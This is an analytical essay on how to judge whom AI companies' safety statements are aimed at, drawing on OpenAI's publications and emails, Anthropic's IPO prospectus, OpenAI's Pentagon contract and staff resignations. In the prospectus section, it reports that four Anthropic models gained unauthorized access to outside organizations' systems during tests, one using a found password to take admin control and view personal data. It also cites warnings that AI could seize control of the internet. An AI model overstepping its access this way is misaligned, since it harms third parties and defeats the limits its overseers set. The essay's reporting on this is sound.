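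The most useful clue is often who the company asks to act, such as legislators who could pass a bill or job seekers who could apply for a job. A safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough, has an unusually clear audience in the executives who use it to decide on a release. Because these executives may have limited technical knowledge, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends charts over text for showing them how much confidence the argument deserves.

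But a company may ask for a law only to look responsible to its staff, expecting that the law will fail and it will never have to comply. Its lobbying records may show whether it tried to get the law passed.

These clues often have a common cause. If a company's policy staff write a post, they will probably publish it before a vote, use legislators' vocabulary and ask legislators for something. Suppose each of these three clues, on its own, would double the odds that the post is for legislators. A reader who treats the clues as independent will multiply the odds by eight, but together they may justify little more than doubling the odds.

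### Counting words

Vocabulary is the easiest clue to measure. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) examined 424 articles from OpenAI's website and 180 publications that OpenAI wrote or co-wrote, from December 2015 to July 2025. "Ethics" or a related word, such as "unethical", appeared in 16 of the web articles (3.8%) and 31 of the publications (17.2%). In 2024, the web articles used "safe" and "safety" 687 times and "ethics" seven times.

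They also read the texts that used the word "ethics". Of the 16 web articles, 11 used it only once. The article with the most uses announced the hiring of a compliance officer whose previous job title at Uber had included "Ethics". OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven used the word in the text.

Wilfley and colleagues infer that OpenAI talks about ethics mainly to academics, who expect it, and about safety to everyone else. That may be right, but they report no adjustment for length, and a longer text has more chances to contain any given word. If the publications were about five times as long as the web articles and used the word equally often per page, about 18% of them would contain it, which would account for the whole gap between the two. Some of the ethical language may also have come from outside partners, who co-wrote 13 of the 30 publications that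 Wilfley and colleagues studied closely, including two of the three that used the word most.

They also conclude that OpenAI engages in ethics-washing, or using ethics to improve its reputation without accepting real constraints. The counts don't show this, since a company that wanted credit for its ethics would presumably mention ethics more often. OpenAI may use the word "safety" because it accurately describes the company's work, or because it lets the company avoid questions about fairness and jobs. Internal guidance on word choice would help settle which explanation is right.

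A simpler problem with word counts is that a word can have more than one meaning. The web articles used "policy" 143 times in 2017, mostly in the technical sense from reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by reward, where a "policy" is the rule by which a system chooses its actions. Someone who saw only the count might think the articles were part of a campaign aimed at governments.

A better study would count words per page and pair each technical paper with the web article that introduced it, so that the topic stayed the same. It could also borrow a method from research on corporate climate reports. Researchers use ClimateBERT, a language model adapted to climate text, to find passages where companies make commitments and to sort the specific ones from the vague ones. They use the share that is vague to measure "cheap talk".

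To apply this to AI, suppose Northlake, the invented company, makes 40 safety commitments in blog posts, 30 of them vague, and 20 in customer contracts, four of them vague. Then 75% of its blog commitments are vague, compared with 20% of its contractual ones, which suggests that it words commitments more carefully when someone can enforce them. But contracts are more specific than blog posts in every industry, so the gap would be stronger evidence if Northlake's rivals had a smaller one. The comparison also doesn't show whether Northlake will keep its specific promises.

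### Comparing what a company tells different people

The best way to test whether a company is tailoring its message is to compare what it tells different audiences about the same topic. An observer can choose one question, such as how likely a model is to help with cyberattacks, and collect what the company told each group about it within a few weeks. The period should be short so that an honest change of mind isn't mistaken for tailoring. For Anthropic, the texts might include Amodei's essays, the prospectus and a leaked memo to staff.

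The observer then has to separate contradictions from differences in emphasis. A company may give a danger two lines in one document and ten pages in another only because the readers need different things. If every company sounds calmer to investors than to legislators, the type of document probably explains the difference. If one company's tone changes far more than its rivals' does, it is more likely to be tailoring its message.

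When public texts show that a message changed, private ones sometimes show why. Musk's lawsuit made an unusual number of private texts public, and OpenAI published others in its own defense. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects emails from both sources. It begins with a May 2015 email in which Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

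OpenAI's early promise of openness is the clearest documented case of a statement with a second audience, in this case potential recruits. In December 2015, OpenAI introduced itself as a nonprofit that would "build value for everyone rather than shareholders" and would strongly encourage its researchers to publish, according to the copy of the announcement in the Future of Life Institute's *OpenAI announced*. The public was the obvious audience. But on January 2, 2016, co-founder Ilya Sutskever emailed Elon Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, though sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes" (full text in Internal Tech Emails). Musk answered "Yup", according to VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk*.

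So the openness was partly meant for researchers whom OpenAI hoped to hire. That doesn't make the public promise false, since OpenAI could want both to share its work and to hire good people. Sutskever also had a safety reason for sharing less later, because he worried that someone unscrupulous with a lot of computing power could use published work to build an unsafe AI. Still, people who took the openness as a lasting principle would have wanted to know that OpenAI's founders saw it as temporary.

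When OpenAI (2024) quoted this email in a blog post that March, it stopped just before the words about recruitment. It marked the cut with an ellipsis and added a numbered note, so the omission is not evidence of concealment. But the omission shows why an observer should look for the full text of any private document that a company quotes in its own defense.

The same post explains the size of OpenAI's first funding announcement. Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, had planned to raise $100 million. Musk wrote that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless", suggested announcing $1 billion, and offered to cover whatever others didn't. By OpenAI's account, the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors. The quoted lines don't identify the audience Musk had in mind, but recruits are a plausible guess. In another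 email, which OpenAI (2024) released that December, Musk said he wanted a result within nine months that would make "key talent around the world" take notice.

Comparing statements made inside a company can also help. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified that Altman falsely told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the company's deployment safety board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Murati now runs a competing company, but she also testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive, so hostility alone is a less convincing explanation for her account. The dispute is also unusually easy to check, because the legal department knows what it decided.

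### What private documents leave open

Even a note someone wrote only for themselves can support opposite conclusions. In September 2017, while OpenAI's founders were arguing about whether to create a for-profit company, Zilis told Musk that Brockman would "like to continue with the non-profit structure". Two months later, Brockman wrote privately, "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". He added that if they formed a for-profit three months later, "then it was a lie". Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that the judge cited both texts when she refused to dismiss Musk's fraud claims. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Are diary entries of Greg Brockman for OpenAI Elon Musk's best evidence* (2026) quotes her as writing that the notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive".

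OpenAI reads the notes the other way. It argues that Brockman and Sutskever refused Musk's request to commit to the nonprofit because they did not want to make a promise they might break. The longer extract it published partly supports this. Right after the line about a lie, Brockman wrote that they could instead tell Musk they had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising went.

A few lines later, though, Brockman wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out". So the draft statement could have been accurate and still have hidden from Musk the fact that mattered most to him as he decided whether to keep funding OpenAI. A record of what Brockman told Musk that month would be better evidence than either side's reading of the notes.

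In May 2026 the jury rejected Musk's lawsuit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* points out that the verdict left open the central question of whether OpenAI serves humanity or its shareholders.

Most private documents also have an audience. Sutskever mentioned recruitment in an email to a major donor who cared a lot about hiring, and he might have given someone else a different reason. Lawyers on each side choose which documents to quote. Executives who have seen their old emails read out in court will probably write more carefully, so private documents may become less revealing.

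Readers tend to find the motive they expect. Suppose one reader thinks there is an 80% chance that a company's warning is aimed at legislators, and another thinks there is a 20% chance. Both then learn that the company's policy staff wrote it, which is twice as likely if the warning is aimed at legislators as if it isn't. Both should now think legislators are a more likely target, with the first reader moving to 89% and the second to 33%. If each instead becomes more confident in their original view, at least one of them is misreading the evidence.

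One safeguard is for readers to write down, before opening a private document, what they would expect it to contain under each possible motive. Another is to remove the company's name, the date and the venue from a set of statements and ask several people to guess the audience of each. The set should include some statements whose audience is known, such as letters to legislators. If people often get those wrong, their guesses about the disputed statements aren't very reliable.

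## Statements to investors and customers

Outsiders rarely see the private documents that might explain a company's motives. But a company that wants to sell shares to the public must publish a long account of its business and accept legal liability for it. Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026. In it, the company repeated claims it had made for years in essays and interviews, but investors could now sue if those claims were false.

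### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's IPO filing runs to about 240,000 words, of which 69,800 describe risks (Chakravorti 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). Its risk section was the longest among the technology listings compared in Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Quantinuum's was second at 50,400 words, and Meta's was 15,600. In the filing from SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, 38 of more than 250 pages cover risk (Ortutay 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

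Many of the risks in Anthropic's SEC filing are ordinary, such as losing key staff or paying for computing power that customers turn out not to need. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the sentence that made headlines, which begins, "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers". The concern is that sufficiently advanced AI could, without appropriate safeguards, pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

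Other passages are more specific. Anthropic tells investors that its most capable models could meaningfully help people trying to make chemical or biological weapons. It calls its safeguards "incomplete" and says people have already got around them. Mills reports that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed system settings and looked at someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that these models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

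In the filing, Anthropic also discusses the conflict between caution and growth. It writes that it has advocated rules that could "slow our growth relative to competitors" (quoted in Lansing, 2026, *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*). It admits that its models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" matching safety measures, as Mills reports. It warns that any safety controversy, "whether actual or perceived", could badly damage its business.

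### How liability changes the cost of a statement

Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in the final registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable. Before Anthropic's filing, The State of AI, a news site, argued that existential risk had been "unusually cheap" for the company to discuss for five years, and that a signed legal document would change this.

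Liability does the most to make statements reliable when they concern facts that a court can check, such as whether a model broke into someone's systems. US courts have held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. Anthropic therefore had a strong reason to disclose the break-ins, and readers can give what it said about them more weight than a blog post.

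Liability is a much weaker reason to believe forecasts of catastrophe, because nobody would be left to sue if AI killed everyone, and the statement that it "could" would still have been true if it didn't.

The penalties are also lopsided. Investors sue when a company hid a danger that later lowered the share price, and rarely because it warned of something that never happened. Suppose omitting a warning would cost a company $500 million if the danger came about, and including it would lower the proceeds of the share sale by $1 million. The company should include the warning whenever it thinks the chance is above 1 in 500. Companies that put the chance at 1% and at 40% will print the same warning, so investors can't tell them apart. If the warning instead lowered the proceeds by $100 million, only a company that put the chance above 20% would include it, and investors would learn much more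 from it.

The extinction warning is probably one of the least likely in the filing to deter investors. There is a serious answer to the question in Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), which treated it as a joke and drafted some mock risk factors. A disaster that killed everyone would make every other investment worthless too, so an investor who fears one has little reason to prefer another company's shares. A lawsuit over a break-in, by contrast, would hurt Anthropic but not its competitors.

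The warning may hurt Anthropic more with other readers. The company says regulators could use its disclosures to justify scrutinizing it more closely than less transparent competitors, and that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation".

Risk factors also protect the company that writes them, because investors who have read a warning will find it harder to argue later that they were misled. These warnings don't commit the company to any action. Anthropic tells investors that it has sought rules that might slow its growth, but this doesn't oblige it to give up any growth. On the cover of the prospectus, Anthropic says that as a public benefit corporation it must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and its public purpose of developing AI responsibly. This gives its directors room to put safety ahead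 of profit but doesn't specify when they have to.

Risk factors exist to inform investors, so they describe danger as damage to the business. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic explains that a flaw in one model could spread to its successors and become hard to detect. Anthropic says that its ability to deploy useful models "could be adversely affected" as a result. Chakravorti objects that the filing covers the harm AI could do to shareholders but leaves out the harm to everyone else. It mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills. Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic also publish a "Public Risk Statement" for people who bear the risks but don't own shares.

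### Calmer than the essays

Mowshowitz complains that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and "in the passive voice", and that it treats misalignment mostly as an ordinary problem. He also thinks Anthropic is downplaying its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

Anthropic's other statements clearly contrast with this. Ortutay reports that in September Amodei warned that in as little as six months to a year, AI might be able to direct enough agents to seize control of the whole internet. That month, after a colleague resigned in protest, Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger put the chance above 10% within the decade and said the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to The State of AI.

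In that sentence of the prospectus, Anthropic concedes that people inside the company have such worries. But it doesn't say who they are or how likely they think the worst case is, so an investor could assume they are a few dissenters and not realize they include the chief executive. This is a large difference in emphasis, though not a contradiction. Amodei's own estimate was also public, so investors could look it up.

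Companies have ordinary legal reasons to write this way. Anthropic can easily prove that "concerns have been raised", but "we think there is a 15% chance" is an opinion it might have to defend in court, and its seven co-founders may not agree on a number. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* also cites Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, as saying that companies going public commonly disclose long lists of risks. A more skeptical reading is that Anthropic softened its language because it was about to ask investors for tens of billions of dollars.

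Anthropic's earlier drafts and its correspondence with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could help show whether the skeptical reading or the legal explanation is right. Anthropic first submitted the document confidentially in June, and a company that does this has to publish its earlier drafts before it starts marketing the shares. The SEC usually releases its correspondence with the company some weeks after a listing. The skeptical reading would be more likely if officials asked for plainer warnings and Anthropic resisted, while the legal explanation would be more likely if they asked Anthropic to cut claims it couldn't support.

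The other is a comparable filing from a competitor, but OpenAI has not made one public. It filed preliminary paperwork in June, and Altman said in September that the company had delayed its plans, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). When OpenAI's prospectus appears, comparing it with Anthropic's should be informative, because Semafor reports that the two companies use different law firms. If OpenAI's lawyers also write that "concerns have been raised", the phrase is probably conventional. If OpenAI instead states plainly what its management believes, Anthropic could have done so too.

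Anthropic's public statements and its prospectus differ most on what the company will do. Before ringing the opening bell at Nasdaq on November 19, Amodei said Anthropic would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. In Mowshowitz's reading, the prospectus makes a much narrower commitment. Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it expects any further slowdown to apply to the whole industry. Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.

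Amodei may have meant only that Anthropic would hold back a particular model until it passed its checks, which Anthropic could do while still building the next one as fast as it can. But many listeners will have heard a broader promise. Until Anthropic says which it meant, it is safer to rely on the narrower version, because lawyers checked it and investors can sue over it.

Outside shareholders will have little direct say in Anthropic's safety decisions. A company owned by the co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most questions, and a separate trust elects a majority of the board. Investors therefore can't vote the founders out for being too cautious or make them keep a safety promise. They can still sell their shares, and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that if Anthropic made safety decisions that hurt profits, the share price would react and investors would have reasons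 to press the company.

### What other companies disclose

The best evidence on how companies normally write about AI risk comes from the annual reports, called 10-Ks, that US public companies must file. Each has a section on the most significant risks to the business. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 of these reports, from over 7,000 companies, for the years 2020 to 2024. The share of companies that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4% to 43%. In 2024, 26% of companies mentioned AI in the risk section but not in the description of their own business.

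They then read 444 sentences about AI risk from the 2024 reports of 50 companies, including the ten largest listed US technology companies. On average, a report contained 11 sentences about legal risks, eight about competition and five about risks to society, such as fraud and cyberattacks. The technology companies tended to blame these risks to society on misuse by others. None of the 50 companies mentioned dangerous AI capabilities or people losing their jobs to AI.

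The sample included Alphabet, whose subsidiary Google DeepMind had published a framework for dangerous capabilities in May 2024. Google DeepMind was therefore discussing these capabilities with researchers and policymakers while Alphabet apparently left them out of its warnings to shareholders. Alphabet may have omitted them because companies have to report only risks that are material to investors, and it earned most of its money from advertising. A more skeptical explanation is that its lawyers saw no advantage in raising the subject. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that fear of liability may discourage companies from admitting their products' limitations. Their keyword search may also have missed some passages.

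If this sample is representative, Anthropic did not copy its extinction warning from standard practice. But it may have had little choice about including one, because after years of publicly warning of catastrophe, it would have struggled to explain to a court why its prospectus left the subject out. The warning is therefore better evidence that Anthropic's lawyers took its earlier statements seriously than of how likely anyone there thinks a catastrophe is.

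Many of the companies in the study used generic language, although the researchers did not measure how common it was. Readers can check for it by asking whether a competitor could print the same sentence with only the name changed. A competitor could print Meta's warning that "there are significant risks involved in developing and deploying AI," but not Anthropic's account of four models getting into real systems.

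### Are the warnings marketing?

People often object that AI companies' warnings of catastrophe help the companies sell. This objection has two versions, which require different evidence.

The argument that safety warnings are marketing has two versions. In the first, a company that says its product could end civilization is also telling investors that the product is extraordinarily capable, and investors pay for capability. In the second, the company describes a frightening technology so that customers will want a careful supplier. Lansing takes roughly the second view, and calls it "good PR" for Anthropic to be loudly aware of the risks because this makes the company look trustworthy to a suspicious public.

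If companies warn of danger because it makes their products seem powerful, they should sound most alarming when they address investors and customers. Anthropic seems to have done the opposite, if Mowshowitz is right about the prospectus. Some of the prospectus does fit the theory, such as the letter in which the founders tell prospective shareholders that "to build AI is to harness cognition itself". But the theory also implies that companies will talk about impressive abilities and avoid embarrassing failures, and Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence is hard to see as an advertisement.

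The second version has better support. Anthropic's warning about safety controversies suggests that its reputation for safety is worth money. In a September essay quoted by NPR, Amodei wrote that the company had tried "to show that it's possible to build carefully and succeed commercially". A bank or hospital has reason to prefer a careful supplier, because a leak or a wrong answer could cost it a lot of money.

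But these customers are paying for reliability and data protection. That doesn't mean they will pay for warnings about extinction, since buying from Anthropic would not protect them if a competitor's model caused it. An observer could check this by reading what Anthropic's salespeople send to customers. If that material covers security and accuracy but never mentions extinction, the extinction warnings are probably meant for another audience.

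The main evidence against both versions is that the warnings have angered powerful people. According to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic tells investors that its safety positions could lead to investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and visa decisions, and that it expects to keep speaking out. A company that issued warnings only to win business would normally tone them down once they lost it more business than they brought in.

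This evidence is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, advertising can be expensive and still pay, so the skeptic can reply that Anthropic gains more from businesses through its reputation than it loses in Washington. Second, Anthropic's most damaging political fight was about military use of its models, not its warnings. Nolan reports that in February, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

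That refusal did hurt Anthropic. Anthropic defended the option of a slowdown in the same week that it filed to go public, and *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* cites what the company has lost over one of its safety positions as a reason not to dismiss it as a hypocrite. But a company can object to surveillance without believing that AI might kill everyone. The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview is more relevant, because Anthropic limited its sales over a danger it had itself described.

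In February 2019, OpenAI announced that it considered its language model GPT-2 too dangerous to release in full, then released it in stages over the rest of the year, as Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts. OpenAI had no commercial product at the time, so it can't have been trying to win customers. But it did want recruits and money, and it set up a for-profit arm the following month. Academics with no AI product to promote have issued similar warnings, which shows that people can hold these beliefs without profiting from them.

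Early warnings count against the idea that companies invented the danger to sell products. They are weaker evidence of why companies repeat the warnings now. Amodei could have believed in the danger for a decade and also noticed that talking about it helps Anthropic's reputation.

### How buyers respond

Both versions of the marketing argument assume that warnings make people more willing to buy. The share sale seems at first to support this. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) reports that Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, and that the shares closed 17% higher on the first day. NPR calls the sale a record and reports that Anthropic raised another $26 billion in a private placement.

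But investors may have bought because of the warnings, despite them, or without reading them. Anthropic's growth is a simpler explanation. Its revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter, up 45% in three months, and Mowshowitz considered even that disappointing. The 10-K study can't show why investors bought, because it measured what companies disclose, not how investors respond.

Now that Anthropic's shares trade every day, researchers can compare how their price moves after each new warning with how the shares of similar companies move. Suppose the gap between Anthropic's daily return and its competitors' typically varies by about 3 percentage points, and a warning raises Anthropic's price by 1%. Researchers would need about 36 separate warnings before the average effect was twice its standard error (3 divided by the square root of 36 is 0.5). They would also have to exclude days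 when Anthropic released a model or reported its earnings, so collecting enough warnings may take years.

Customers would be easier to study. Researchers could show corporate buyers the same AI product with a randomly assigned description that warns of catastrophe, describes security features or does neither. If the catastrophe warning won no more sales than the plain description, the argument that such warnings are marketing would be much weaker, at least for business customers. Companies that sell to businesses also often record why a customer chose them or went elsewhere, and Anthropic's records could show how often customers mentioned safety and what they meant by it.

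## Statements to employees and recruits

Outsiders can only guess how customers weigh safety warnings, but employees sometimes react publicly. They sign letters, criticize their employer under their own names, or resign.

AI companies have to take employees' concerns seriously, because experienced researchers are scarce and competitors want to hire them. In 2018, Google employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Their objections contributed to Google's decision not to renew the contract, according to Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026). Amazon and Microsoft then took over the work, so the project continued without Google.

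The staff who test a model help keep the company's public claims about those tests honest. But most employees can't read a classified contract or know what executives intend, so a company can reassure them about those subjects with statements alone.

Suppose researchers at Northlake, the invented company, will quit if they think a military contract lacks real limits, and that losing them would cost Northlake 10. Insisting on real limits would cost 6 in lost business. Vague limits would cost only 1, plus the 10 if staff recognize that the limits are vague. Northlake does better with real limits only if staff have a better than even chance of recognizing vague ones. That chance would rise if an independent lawyer could read the contract for the staff, but not if Northlake sent another reassuring memo.

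### OpenAI's Pentagon agreement

On February 26, 2026, while Anthropic was refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that the company shared Anthropic's "red lines" against mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. He also wrote that he wanted a Pentagon deal for OpenAI, covering any use "except those which are unlawful or unsuited to cloud deployments", according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). Altman therefore did tell staff about the talks, and a careful reader could have noticed that the limits might depend on what the law already prohibited.

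Employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits. The letter had more than 200 signatures before OpenAI announced its deal, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), and nearly 900 by March 10. The news site Hvylya reports that *The Atlantic* counted nearly 100 signers from OpenAI.

On the afternoon of February 27, Altman told a staff meeting that the government was willing to write OpenAI's red lines into a contract, Goldman reports in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (2026). He announced the deal publicly a few hours later. The next day OpenAI published three limits and an excerpt from the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), and it added more contract language on March 2.

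| Announced limit | Contract excerpt, February 28 | Added March 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as consistent with existing law | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased personal data |
| No directing of autonomous weapons | No independent directing of weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | Nothing |
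| No high-stakes automated decisions | No such decisions where the same rules require human approval | Nothing |

The first contract text was clearly narrower than the announced limits. OpenAI argued that other safeguards made up the difference. Its models would run only in the cloud and not, for example, on board a drone. OpenAI would control the software that screens requests, and its security-cleared staff would be involved. The company said these protections were stronger than those in any earlier classified agreement, including Anthropic's. It said it had moved quickly to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the AI industry, and had asked the government to offer every AI company the same terms.

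Some employees were not persuaded. Kahn's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (2026) reports that Leo Gao, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, called the additional restrictions "window dressing". According to Gold's *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal*, Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety, asked for "independent legal counsel" to analyze the revised wording. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics, resigned, saying that surveillance and lethal autonomy "deserved more deliberation than they got".

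The complaints seem to have had some effect. On February 28, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, Katrina Mulligan, said the company couldn't "protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets". Two days later, the contract ruled out using such data to monitor Americans. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the new surveillance language "a significant improvement" but pointed out that it didn't address autonomous weapons, as Nolan reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (2026). Altman announced the changes in a memo to staff, which he also shared publicly, and conceded that the original deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

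That memo was formally addressed to employees, and Kahn thought some of OpenAI's posts from the weekend before also seemed aimed at them. But ChatGPT users were protesting too, and Claude had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's App Store, so outsiders can't tell how much of the revision was meant for staff.

Staff also could not easily tell how much protection they had won. OpenAI said government rules barred it from publishing the full contract, and Bullock said nobody could judge the limits without it. On February 28, OpenAI had said it was "confident" that its safeguards and contract would prevent mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. On March 4, an OpenAI policy official said the terms of the safeguards "are still being negotiated", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. Perhaps only technical details remained, but OpenAI had told its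 staff and the public that it was confident in the safeguards before it had finished negotiating them.

### Amodei's memo to his own staff

Within hours of OpenAI's announcement, Amodei sent a 1,600-word memo about it to Anthropic's more than 2,000 employees. He wrote that OpenAI cared more about "placating employees" than about preventing abuse, according to TechRadar's *'Straight up lies'*. He estimated that safeguards like OpenAI's were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater", reasoning that a model can't determine whether a human will approve a strike or whether the data it is analyzing came from Americans.

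Amodei based part of this on a sales pitch from Palantir, the defense contractor through which Anthropic had served government agencies. Palantir had offered Anthropic and OpenAI software to block certain uses, and Amodei wrote that Palantir had assumed Anthropic's real problem was unhappy employees who needed placating. If his account is accurate, it shows how one supplier thought about AI companies' staff, but it isn't evidence of OpenAI's motive. The Decoder also reports, citing a person who knew OpenAI's plans, that OpenAI was not working with Palantir on defense.

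Amodei's memo is a rival's guess about whom OpenAI was addressing, and he was himself addressing Anthropic's staff. They had just watched their company lose its government business, and they would find that easier to accept if they believed OpenAI had given in. He also wrote that his main concern was to keep OpenAI's account from persuading its employees, whom he called "sort of a gullible bunch". Anthropic might want to hire those employees. Engineers can still test his technical argument without knowing why he made it.

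Nolan reports in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’* (2026) that critics pointed out many OpenAI employees had signed letters backing Anthropic's limits. The letters make "gullible" look unfair, but they support Amodei's claim about the audience, since OpenAI's leaders had good reason to reassure staff who had objected in writing before the deal was announced.

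OpenAI's motives remain unclear. On the charitable reading, Altman shared his employees' concerns, negotiated too fast and then fixed the contract. On Amodei's reading, OpenAI wanted the contract and looked for wording its staff would tolerate. Drafts from the negotiations would help show which reading is right. The charitable one would be more likely if OpenAI had asked for a ban on using purchased data before anyone complained, and Amodei's would be more likely if it first asked after the backlash.

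*The Information* published the memo on March 4. The next day, Amodei apologized "for the tone" in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026). He said the memo was out of date and did not reflect his "careful or considered views", but he did not withdraw any particular claim about OpenAI. The apology was probably meant mostly for the Pentagon. The rest of the statement stresses what Anthropic and the military have in common, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo criticizing Trump* (2026) reported that the memo had put their negotiations in jeopardy.

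People exaggerate in private too, especially within hours of losing a fight, so the leaked version may be no closer to what Amodei really thought than the apology was.

### When staff speak in public

Employees' statements need the same scrutiny. Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signers included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. Employees risk little by signing a letter that their company's leaders have signed, so the number of signatures is weaker evidence of dissent than the February letter, in which OpenAI's staff opposed terms their leaders might accept.

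Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, 2026). He said OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first".

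Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested and become his to keep. He used this to answer the charge that warnings are marketing, telling Axios in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still held shares in OpenAI, but he criticized both companies, so it's hard to see the resignation as an attempt to raise their value. He may have gained in other ways, since his post drew more than 115 million views.

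The resignation is good evidence that Coxon believes the danger is serious. It is much weaker evidence that Anthropic has been careless, because he told Axios he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he worried that it would have to later. He also said that executives and senior researchers who sound measured in the press express fear in private (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026).

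Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, gave his extinction estimate in a public reply agreeing with Coxon. He added that Anthropic "is trying its best" but was "not clearly on track" to a plan for aligning superintelligence, as quoted in The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Samuel Marks, who also leads a team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

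A charitable reader will conclude that Anthropic lets its staff say alarming things in public and keep their jobs. A skeptic will reply that these admissions suit Anthropic, because worried researchers learn from them that their colleagues take the danger seriously, which is a reason to stay or to join. Anthropic's tolerance would face a harder test if a senior employee publicly said the company should stop training its next model. If that person kept the same job and influence, the charitable reading would be much stronger.

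Anonymous sources can say such things at less risk. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees called executives out of touch with the risks, which is hard to reconcile with Marks's claim that senior people worry most.

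OpenAI answered that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and added that the company had delayed the start of training for one recent model to improve security. The claim about the delay is more useful than the general statement, because employees would know whether the delay happened.

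Two dozen sources are enough to show that the worry exists at both companies, but not how common it is. In a company of 2,000 people, a determined reporter could probably find 25 alarmed employees whether there were 100 of them or 1,000. An anonymous survey of all staff, run by someone outside the company, would give a much better estimate and could also test what Marks said about seniority.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

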